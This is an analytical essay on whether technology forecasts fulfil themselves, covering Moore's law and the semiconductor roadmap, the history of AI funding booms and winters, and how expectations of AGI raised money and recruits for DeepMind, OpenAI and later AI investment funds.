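Loose definitions still make it easy to say that the law holds. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, a history of the company, counts chips with 30 billion transistors in 2017 as complying with the 1975 prediction. They do comply if the doubling every two years starts from Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, because that gives 19 billion by 2017. But starting from the 65,000 components forecast for 1975 gives 136 billion, more than four times as many as the chips had.

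### Selling the forecast

Moore and Noyce left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Moore later said that, as far as he knew, nobody had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast. But *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a study in the business history journal *Enterprise & Society*, describes Moore's law as a tool he designed to speed up innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips and beat other firms.

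Intel had a particular reason to want others to believe in Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an essay by the historian Cyrus Mody, explains that Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and did little basic research. This let them turn research into products within months, but it also meant that Intel relied on other companies for long-range research and on suppliers for new materials and machines. Delays at those suppliers would delay Intel too. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily throughout the industry.

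There was also an engineering argument for Moore's law. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who gave the law its name, worked out in the late 1960s that shrinking a transistor makes it faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient at the same time. He took Moore's graphs to electronics companies, universities and the armed forces to persuade them that the shrinking could continue. This is the first step of van Lente and Rip's cycle, except that Mead could point to calculations and to chips already on sale.

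Competition, as well as belief in the law, put pressure on chip makers. In the late 1970s Japanese firms entered the market for memory chips, while also taking part in a joint research programme, about 40 per cent of which their government paid for. The next chip, the 64K, held four times as much data as the one before. Most American firms tried to make it with new techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years, when few firms could make a given chip, customers would have waited. But the Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier, and controlled it by the time most of the American chips appeared.

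A firm that came late to market lost money because the leaders had already built up production and cut their prices, and trying to leap ahead risked making a firm late. Competition could therefore hold the industry close to a common pace even if no one had heard of Moore's law.

### Why suppliers needed a common target

In the early 1990s, the American chip industry's trade association began publishing a roadmap, a shared and dated list of technical targets. By the end of the decade, chip makers from Europe and Asia had joined, making it international. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* credits Moore and his associates with establishing both the national and international versions to set the direction and timing of innovation.

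Suppose a chip maker wants to print finer lines in 1999. It needs a new lens and a new light source for the machine that projects the pattern onto silicon, and a chemical coating that reacts to that light. A different company makes each of these. If the lens is ready in 1999 but the coating only in 2002, the lens maker has spent its money three years too early and earns nothing in the meantime. The coating maker faces the same risk if the lens is late. Neither can see the other's progress, and both may have good reasons to keep their plans secret.

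A public date solves much of this problem. Each supplier can aim for 1999 because it expects the others to do the same. Economists call it strategic complementarity when one party's investment makes investing more worthwhile for others. Mody makes essentially this argument in IEEE Spectrum, writing that firms "not fully transparent to one another" need a target. He compares Moore's law to legislation, an idea he takes from the historian David Brock. Brock holds that the leading institutions in effect agreed to keep the law going because it was useful. Even the heads of chip companies felt bound by it, because they believed their competitors and partners were.

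The roadmap turned a general promise into requirements a chemist could work on. The head of Rohm and Haas, which sold materials to chip makers, said the association specified what performance it needed and by when. This fits van Lente and Rip's model well, though their idea of a protected space fits less well. Chip makers sold each generation of chips and used the income to develop the next, so they depended much less on a patient sponsor than the membrane researchers did.

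Suppliers mainly needed to agree on a date, and a slightly different one might have worked equally well. To that extent, the belief in a two-year cycle was arbitrary in Biggs's sense, because a different belief could have produced a different reality. But the range of workable cycles was limited, and suppliers would not have coordinated around a roadmap with a doubling every month.

### Prophecy, tool or trend

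In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", explaining that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to its pace. Mead said that the law "is really about people's belief system". Both men had watched the industry follow the law, but Moore's explanation is as much about competition as belief. A firm may keep up because it has seen a rival's chip, even if it has no expectations about the next ten years.

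The *Enterprise & Society* study's reading of Moore's law as a tool requires only that Intel gained when suppliers worked to its timetable, whether or not Moore or anyone else believed the forecast. This seems the best account of the roadmap years, when Intel was dominant enough to set the pace. It explains the earlier years less well, because chips had been improving exponentially since the early 1960s, before Intel existed, and Japanese firms set the pace in memory chips in the early 1980s at Intel's expense.

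Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks that the trend comes mostly from the technology. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay he wrote for The Technium around 2009, he points out that several trends were under way before anyone had noticed them. Forecasts cannot have caused that early improvement. The density of magnetic disks was already growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. The cost of reading DNA was already falling when reviewers told the scientist who had plotted the decline that they knew of no such trend. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 had bought since 1900, and found exponential growth through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to chips.

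That argument is sound for the early years of each trend. It shows that forecasts were not needed to start the trends, but it does not rule out that they had an effect later. Kurzweil's curve also depends on choosing one measure out of many after seeing the results.

Kelly also argues that if belief drove progress, it would work equally well everywhere. He writes that investors would have loved solar panels and batteries to follow Moore's law, but he is wrong that panels had not become exponentially cheaper. The costs that Kavlak and colleagues collected fell by about 10 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012. A weaker version of his argument holds, because chip density doubled about every two years and enthusiasm did not make solar panels improve at anything like that rate, so the material seems to limit how fast people can improve a technology.

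He concludes in The Technium that the improvement was inevitable but its speed was not, and some of his best examples show money changing the speed. IBM improved the density of its disks by about 25 per cent a year for 35 years, a pace that let it keep its profits high. Then smaller competitors began to improve faster. In 1990 IBM ordered its engineers to reach 60 per cent a year, everyone spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling each year. Many people would probably have believed that the old rate was a law of nature if a disk manufacturer had published it as one.

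### Did the forecast change the pace?

To show that Moore's law was self-fulfilling, one would have to show that chips would have improved more slowly if nobody had believed it. Accurate forecasts can't settle this. Forecasts that misjudged the engineering are more useful, because progress should still have moved towards them if belief was driving the industry.

Moore's 1975 forecast was wrong in this way. He expected about five more years of rapid growth, but the new memory failed and the industry did not find another way to reach his figures. This fits his recollection that nobody was planning around them.

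The roadmap offers a later test, because it set targets for many things besides transistor density. The 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, and the same companies read it with the same incentives to keep up. By the middle of the decade chips were overheating, and most processors stayed at 3 or 4 gigahertz while transistor density kept rising. The shared target evidently did not produce an improvement that physics made impractical.

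A forecast can also fail because people act to beat it. Moore recalled that when chip makers realised a new manufacturing process was arriving every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition. "We changed the slope," he said. If he was right about their motive, the three-year forecast defeated itself by prompting firms to move faster. His memory is the main evidence for that motive, though, and the firms might have sped up anyway.

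Suppliers' records would provide better evidence. A historian could check whether equipment makers changed their budgets after the roadmap's editors moved a target, and whether anything else could explain the change. Revisions with no technical cause, such as an editorial compromise, would provide the strongest evidence. Until someone has done this, it is reasonable to think that the roadmaps saved the industry some waiting and waste, but not to estimate how much.

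### The slowdown and the end of the roadmap

Intel fell behind its own schedule in the 2010s. In 2015 its chief executive said that the gap between generations was now closer to two and a half years than to two, and the following generation was about three years late. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, and its replacement also covers whole computer systems.

Intel was still publicly committed to Moore's law, and still spending heavily on it, when its engineers ran into trouble. If belief had been the main thing sustaining the pace of progress, we would expect people to lose faith before progress slowed, but at Intel the order was closer to the reverse. Earlier predictions that the law would end had also had little effect. Scientists at IBM said in 1978, and again in 1988, that it had ten years left.

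The end of the roadmap was probably more a result of the slowdown and of changes in the industry than a cause of them. Each generation of chips had taken more research than the last, and by the late 2010s only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese firm TSMC were still trying to make the most advanced ones. A public list of targets was less useful to so few companies, because they could sign contracts directly with their suppliers. In 2012 all three had bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing chips, and paid for part of its research.

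This supports the view of the law as a tool that people dropped when it no longer suited them. But Intel cannot have been the only company using it, because TSMC overtook Intel and kept improving its chips. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor made by TSMC, has 208 billion transistors. Doubling the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 1971 processor every two years until 2024 gives a similar number, 218 billion. However, the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon side by side, and whether it counts as one chip depends on the definition.

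Kelly foresaw this in The Technium. He wrote that as one trend slows, people start to measure something else, so Moore's law, suitably redefined, will never end. That may describe how people behave, but a law that people can redefine to fit any result cannot help to explain the results.

### Promises that nobody accepted

Sociologists of expectations have mostly studied promises that won support. They have included failed technologies, such as Dutch biogas and pig organs for transplant, but these had already attracted money and researchers when they failed. A promise that no sponsor took up leaves little to study. The promise-requirement cycle therefore describes how an accepted promise becomes a plan, not how often promises are accepted. It may also make promises look more powerful than they are, since we would not hear of equally eloquent ones that changed nothing.

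Researchers could reduce the problem by starting from a funder's archive of applications, including rejected ones, and following what happened to each technology. Applications that narrowly succeeded or failed would be the most useful, since they should have been about equally promising.

A small example of this comes from the early chip industry. At a meeting in New York in 1964, executives from several electronics companies forecast where the industry would be in about ten years, and Moore later checked their predictions. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together these forecasts imply that 3,000 wafers would meet the world's needs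 for $30,000 a year, so at least one had to be wrong. Moore had thought Haggerty the most perceptive, but Haggerty's figure turned out to be far too low.

Moore and his colleagues at Fairchild, who were struggling to make a handful of gates at the time, thought the number Knowles predicted was ridiculous, but the industry reached it. Although engineers may have been acting on other hopeful forecasts, including Moore's own a year later, they did not have to believe Knowles's forecast for it to come true.

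## Funding booms and AI winters before deep learning

AI went through two booms and two slumps before the present boom. The slumps, known as AI winters, were periods when funding and interest fell sharply. A belief that AI has failed could fulfil itself. Funders stop paying, researchers leave, and the lack of results then seems to prove the funders right. If the research had already stalled when the money stopped, the funders may have been responding to a real lack of progress. Even then, a cut can prolong a stall, so the order of events alone doesn't show whether the belief fulfilled itself.

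### Machine translation

From the mid-1950s, American government agencies paid for computer programs to translate Russian documents into English. Hutchins (2014) recounts that by 1964 the agencies were worried about the lack of progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In November 1966 the committee reported that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

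ALPAC argued partly that nobody needed machine translation. Reviewing the report thirty years later in *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) notes that one government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and reproduce the output, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. The committee added that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need.

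The ALPAC report put government spending on machine translation over the previous ten years at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks the figure was closer to $12–13 million, since the report's total seems to include a lot of computer equipment. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years after 1966. But the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended their projects in 1962, and Harvard had done so in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC explicitly criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Two other projects continued after the report, one until 1972 and the other until 1975. Both the disappointment and a good part of the cuts therefore came before the report.

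The verdict may still have held the technology back. Hutchins criticizes the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that handled only a restricted set of sentences. He also writes that progress continued in Europe and Japan while the United States neglected the subject.

That continued work allows a rough test. If ALPAC's pessimism had been the main obstacle, researchers abroad should have produced good general translation in the 1970s. They didn't, and when it came decades later, it relied on neural networks. The committee's forecast therefore looks correct for the near future rather than self-fulfilling. Rougher systems did come into use, however. A former Georgetown researcher kept developing his own program, and in 1970 the Air Force began using its successor, Systran.

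### The perceptron

The perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple units that learns from examples. Frank Rosenblatt developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with money from the Office of Naval Research. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A network with only one layer of adjustable weights has strict limits. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and fires when

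w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

We want the unit to fire when exactly one input is 1. It must not fire when both are 0, so the threshold θ cannot be negative. It must fire for each input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Training cannot fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold meets all these conditions.

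A second layer removes the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train two layers. Rosenblatt listed this among his unsolved problems in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked on it for years. Widrow later told Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, that they had tried again and again but never succeeded. Around 1965 Widrow moved to adaptive filters, which use a single trainable unit and worked very well for cancelling echoes on telephone lines. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gave up neural networks in about 1966, as its money was running out.

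Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. They started writing *Perceptrons* several years before it was published in 1969, partly to stop money going to neural networks. In the book, they proved that single-layer networks could not do certain things and guessed that multilayer networks would be no better. Many readers treated the guess as another proof. Papert (1988) admitted that the book had shown "something much less" than the death of neural networks.

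Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, argues that nothing in the proofs required researchers to abandon the whole approach. He thinks they did so because symbolic AI had better access to computers and the backing of the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. This explains well why the rejection was so sweeping. But his own chronology shows that two of the three main groups had run into technical trouble and left about three years before the book came out, so the book cannot have caused that stall.

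Rosenblatt did stay, and he was short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said it could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. He was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. A colleague at Cornell remembered much larger grants, which he said disappeared after the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that limited the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but Minsky and Papert are not blamed in either. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons shortly before he died in 1971.

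Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that the book had been so thorough that no one published another significant paper on the subject for ten years. The boast recalls Merton's "reign of error", and it was untrue. Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and others published important work on neural networks in the 1970s. Much of it came from Europe and Japan and was closer to brain science than to AI.

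### Lighthill and the first winter

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson, *NLP Meets the World*, 2025). He was harshest about robotics, but thought computer models of the brain could succeed if researchers worked closely with psychologists and neurobiologists.

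British funders then cut AI research, mainly in robotics. Mitchell describes sharp decreases in both Britain and the United States, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives a more mixed picture of American funding. DARPA had begun to ask for more tangible results in 1969, and the Mansfield Amendment pushed it further in that direction. Lighthill's report then prompted the Defense Department to set up its own review, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work for particular military missions. DARPA's support for the three leading universities hardly fell at first. Lighthill's report therefore strengthened a shift already under way in America, and some of the "winter" there was a change in what the money was for.

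The case that robotics had stalled is weaker. SRI's robot, Shakey, could find its way around a room of large blocks and push them about, and such projects had produced useful ideas about machine vision. Lighthill complained that these results fell far short of the promises.

Those promises had also helped to raise money. In 1970 *Life* quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, thought much of the article was rubbish but told Olazaran that it had been good for the group in some ways because "we got a lot of notoriety from it". Olazaran thinks it helped the group get funding. Within a few years, reviewers were judging the field against the same sort of forecast and finding it disappointing.

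### The Fifth Generation and its rivals

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Olazaran gives its budget as $850 million. The American and British governments feared falling behind and responded quickly. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years. Britain's Alvey programme was worth about £350 million, part of it from industry.

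The link from expectation to investment is unusually clear here, because Japan's announcement changed budgets in other countries before anyone had built the machines. But the expectation was partly about a rival. An American official could doubt that the Japanese would succeed and still think doing nothing was too risky.

The National Research Council's figures show how much the American budget grew. The middle row of the table is the difference between the Council's totals with and without Strategic Computing.

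| Federal spending on AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other programmes | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

Private investors then backed companies that sold expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). They also backed companies that built expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

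DARPA had asked for three demonstrations: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. The contractors struggled to meet the milestones. The Apollo programme had mostly applied established science, but Strategic Computing also needed new science, which a larger budget doesn't guarantee. Expert systems were brittle because the human specialists relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules. The Fifth Generation ran into similar problems. It produced parallel computers for running logic programs, but few people wanted them because ordinary machines were improving so fast.

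The American funding did improve AI, though not in the way the forecasts had said, and expectations fell anyway. Strategic Computing revived DARPA's work on speech recognition, with annual tests that let every group see which methods worked and copy them. Dragon Systems, a small company, received the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and in 1997 it sold a program that could take dictation at normal speaking speed. By then, according to one estimate, more than 12,000 expert systems were also in use.

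### What started the second winter

According to Wilson's summary, the AI researcher James Hendler gives three causes for the AI winter of the late 1980s. First, American funders had cut AI research in the 1970s, and the effect was felt five to ten years later, as existing grants ran out. Second, AI researchers stopped counting expert systems as a success of their field. Third, cheap computers disrupted the AI business.

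The first cause fits the dates poorly. Cuts made around 1974 should have hurt between 1979 and 1984, when the field was entering a boom. They may have left companies with fewer new ideas to sell later, but this is hard to check. Federal spending was still rising in 1988, a year after the market for LISP machines collapsed, so a shortage of public money can't have started the slump. Customers had found that general-purpose workstations did the same work for less. DARPA's cuts came later, when its budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

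AI's reputation also fell further than its use. Mitchell was advised in 1990 to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Yet American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Changes in patent rules explain some of this rise, but people do not seem to have given up on the technology.

### Would steady funding have brought neural networks sooner?

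The best reason to think so is that the missing training method required a new idea rather than a new machine. Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units were either on or off. Changing a weight slightly in such a network usually changes no output, so you can't tell whether it helped. If the units respond smoothly, a small change in any weight slightly raises or lowers the final error. Back-propagation works backwards from the output to calculate these effects for every layer, then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

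Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, his work continued only in a limited way because major funding for neural networks was hard to find until the mid-1980s. With more people in the field, somebody would probably have found or noticed the method earlier. But Widrow's group had funding and able people in the early 1960s and looked for such a method without finding it.

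Hardware is the main reason to doubt that more funding would have brought deep learning much sooner. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million operations a second, so it would have needed about a century. The Cray-2 of 1985 would have needed about eight years. Two gaming graphics cards did it in less than a week. AlexNet also learned from more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers had collected from the web.

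The 25 or so years after 1986 suggest, more strongly than any calculation, that money and the right idea were not enough. Researchers now had a training method, and interest and funding had revived. But as Mitchell describes, the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on fairly simple problems and could not scale up to complex ones. That changed only around 2010, with much more data, fast parallel chips and better training techniques.

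Two officials who had dealt with neural networks at the Office of Naval Research also doubted that more money would have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron, said that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff thought that most research programmes make 80 or 90 per cent of their progress in the first few years, and he had often heard scientists say they needed just one more year and one more million dollars. The two officials may well be right, but their office had declined to pay for Rosenblatt's larger machines, so both had an interest in defending that decision.

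DARPA spent $3 million a year on speech recognition from 1971. After five years, a system at Carnegie Mellon University had come close to the original targets and may have exceeded them, but people disagreed about the tests, and DARPA dropped the planned second phase. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon, took it to IBM, which kept paying for research. Their program needed about an hour on an IBM mainframe to decode one sentence. They left to found Dragon Systems and sold simpler products until desktop computers were fast enough. The method survived DARPA's cut because IBM supported it, but steady funding did not much shorten the wait for faster hardware.

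With steady funding, neural network researchers might have had back-propagation some years earlier and used it for small tasks, such as reading the handwritten numbers on cheques, which banks were using neural networks to do by the 1990s. But they very probably could not have trained anything like AlexNet in 1980. The belief that neural networks were a dead end was false, and the neglect it caused may have delayed these smaller uses. The narrower forecast that they would do nothing spectacular for a long time would almost certainly have come true even with steady funding.

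If everyone had acted on the pessimism, the delay could have been much longer. Geoffrey Hinton was among the few who worked on neural networks in Britain in the 1970s. He helped make back-propagation widely known in 1986 and later helped build AlexNet.

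## How expectations of AI raise money and recruit people

In 2010, two years before AlexNet, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI, which few academics or investors then took seriously. Their early backers included Peter Thiel, an American technology investor, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Elon Musk. Tallinn and Musk thought AI might be dangerous, and Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make a profit. Google bought DeepMind the same year.

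People who fund AI may misstate their reasons. A private email written before the decision is better evidence than testimony given years later, because the writer doesn't yet know how things will turn out, though he may still be trying to persuade the reader. Many such emails are now public because Musk sued OpenAI, which he helped found, and its head, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warns that the latest batch is a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims.

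### Warnings that recruit

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for about two decades that a machine much cleverer than people would probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) describes this as a retort, since Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman for humanity's coming doom two months earlier. Altman was probably teasing him, but the claim about DeepMind has some independent support, because Hassabis and Legg got to know Thiel through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run.

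Altman's emails broadly support the part about OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, begins with an email Altman sent Musk in May 2015, while he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

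People who warn about AI say that it will be enormously powerful, which interests ambitious people, and that a great deal depends on who controls it. Someone who takes this seriously could campaign for regulation or pay for safety research. But if they also believe that nobody can stop AI, building it may look like the best way to influence it. Altman's belief that AI was unstoppable gave him a reason to start another laboratory, which made AI harder to stop. He was preparing a public letter on regulation at the time and suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

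Musk specifically feared DeepMind. He wrote in February 2016 that it was "causing me extreme mental stress", and he guessed that its chance of building what he called a deep mind would pass 10 per cent within two or three years. In the same message he wrote that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so the guess may have been deliberately high. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he told the jury in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance." By then he had a legal interest in stressing public-spirited motives, but he had written much the same in his old emails.

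Warnings have recruited people to dangerous technologies before. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, recalls that H. G. Wells described a war with atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Ten years later, Wells told an interviewer that it might take centuries to put atomic science to practical use. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933, while fleeing Germany, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that somebody had to develop the bomb before the Nazis did. The German bomb programme turned out to be far behind the American one.

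### What a billion-dollar promise was for

OpenAI's founders first thought of announcing $100 million in funding. Musk objected in November 2015 that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. A few weeks later he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract the best researchers.

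According to OpenAI's account, reported by Metz and Ghaffary (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly a seventh of the announced $1 billion. We can't tell whether Musk would have paid the rest, because he stopped funding OpenAI after a quarrel over control. In the first two years, though, the announced billion mainly helped OpenAI recruit people by signalling that the laboratory would last.

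Recruits took large pay cuts to join OpenAI. In early 2016 it offered new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. It also gave its founding team a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares, and hesitated over the difference. Another had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million. Researchers who accept such a cut presumably believe in the project, though they may also like their future colleagues or expect to be richer later.

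OpenAI soon needed money as well as belief to recruit and keep people. When Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make counteroffers to the whole founding team, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two years later Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

### Forecasts as a request for capital

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet and found OpenAI, sent Musk a memo on the business of building AGI. He argued that past breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their work during longer waits, and that faster hardware therefore lets them try a wider range of ideas. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. After four years, he thought, each overnight experiment would be large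 enough to produce AGI with the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find.

The forecast led to a proposal that OpenAI go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs. Its staff would grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

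His emails that month contained enough dated predictions to check.

| Sutskever's forecast, July 2017 | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Program beats all humans at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game | August 2017 | Beat leading professionals that month |
| Complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | Still unsolved |
| Robot hand solves a real Rubik's cube | September 2017 | October 2019 |
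| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Arguably ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still unsolved |

A backer who checked the list in 2020 would have had good reason to distrust its dates. The underlying claim, that much larger experiments would bring much better results, has held up far better, but the experiments have cost far more. OpenAI and its rivals have long since spent more than $10 billion.

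In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that "AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that these people were willing to donate and even keener to invest. He was saying directly that a forecast was raising money, but he was also trying to persuade Musk that OpenAI could grow without becoming part of Tesla, so he had a reason to sound confident.

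Belief in AGI brought OpenAI about $135 million in gifts, but it took the prospect of profit as well to bring in billions. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI said it had been unable to raise the billions it needed as a non-profit. It created a company in which first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit.

Musk had given up on OpenAI by then. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work, had told him that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, and that OpenAI could not pay for enough of it. In December 2018, by OpenAI's account, Musk wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". His pessimism did not extend to the technology. When he left OpenAI, he had said he would build AGI at Tesla, and OpenAI dates the founding of his own AI company, xAI, to March 2023. In his newsletter,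 thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz had pleaded with Musk not to start an AI company, complaining that he was alarmed about AI again and wanted to compete with the company he had founded to compete with Google.

### Why Microsoft refused and then paid

Microsoft turned down a large request from OpenAI in 2017 but invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's founders were promising AGI both times, so the promise alone can't explain the change.

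In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train its Dota program. Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the result would be the most impressive thing in the history of AI. One of Nadella's cloud executives replied that the cost made it a "non-starter". Nadella told colleagues in an email, quoted by TechCentral.ie, that OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs, judging by what Musk was telling everyone. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called himself "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, and the head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of one. OpenAI rented the computers from Google instead.

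By June 2019 Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried". He and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board for $1 billion to invest in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's account of the trial exhibits, Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data centres to build. Hood thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn the most from selling it computing. Bill Gates preferred that Microsoft do the work itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to go ahead because OpenAI's research on language models looked more promising than the alternatives.

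This decision depended on expectations about cloud sales, language models and a rival, but nobody at Microsoft needed to believe that AGI was near to make it. Scott was responding to what Google had already done, and both he and Nadella were responding to a line of research they could inspect. That February, OpenAI had published GPT-2, a language model that wrote surprisingly coherent paragraphs. Kaplan and his colleagues did not publish their scaling law until the following January, although OpenAI may have shown Microsoft unpublished results before then.

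Within six months, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. In 2022 it was considering investing up to another $10 billion, and according to notes by the OpenAI executive Mira Murati, Altman told staff that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify it. OpenAI expanded its sales team. This closely resembles van Lente and Rip's promise-requirement cycle, with Microsoft as the sponsor that turns a vague promise into a specific target.

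It is harder to say whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has paid off. A Microsoft executive testified that the partnership had produced about $9.5 billion in direct revenue by March 2025, less than the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest. TechCentral.ie puts the value of Microsoft's stake at $228 billion, but that figure depends on what investors expect OpenAI to earn.

### An essay that became a fund

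Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started an investment fund based on his extrapolation of AI progress. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimated that training compute was growing about 3.2-fold a year and that algorithms were improving at the same rate. Together these would multiply effective compute by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years, about as large a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Adding further gains from letting models use tools and work by themselves, he concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He also wrote that AGI would give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", so America had to build it before China did.

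He then started an investment fund with the same name as the essay. His backers included the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by August 2025 he managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. He had never been a professional investor, so the essay must have been a large part of why people invested with him.

The fund's effect on AI is less clear. It mostly bought shares in listed companies, such as suppliers of chips and electricity. When a fund buys shares from another investor, the company receives nothing, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Such a fund can also profit well before 2027 if enough other investors come to agree with the essay.

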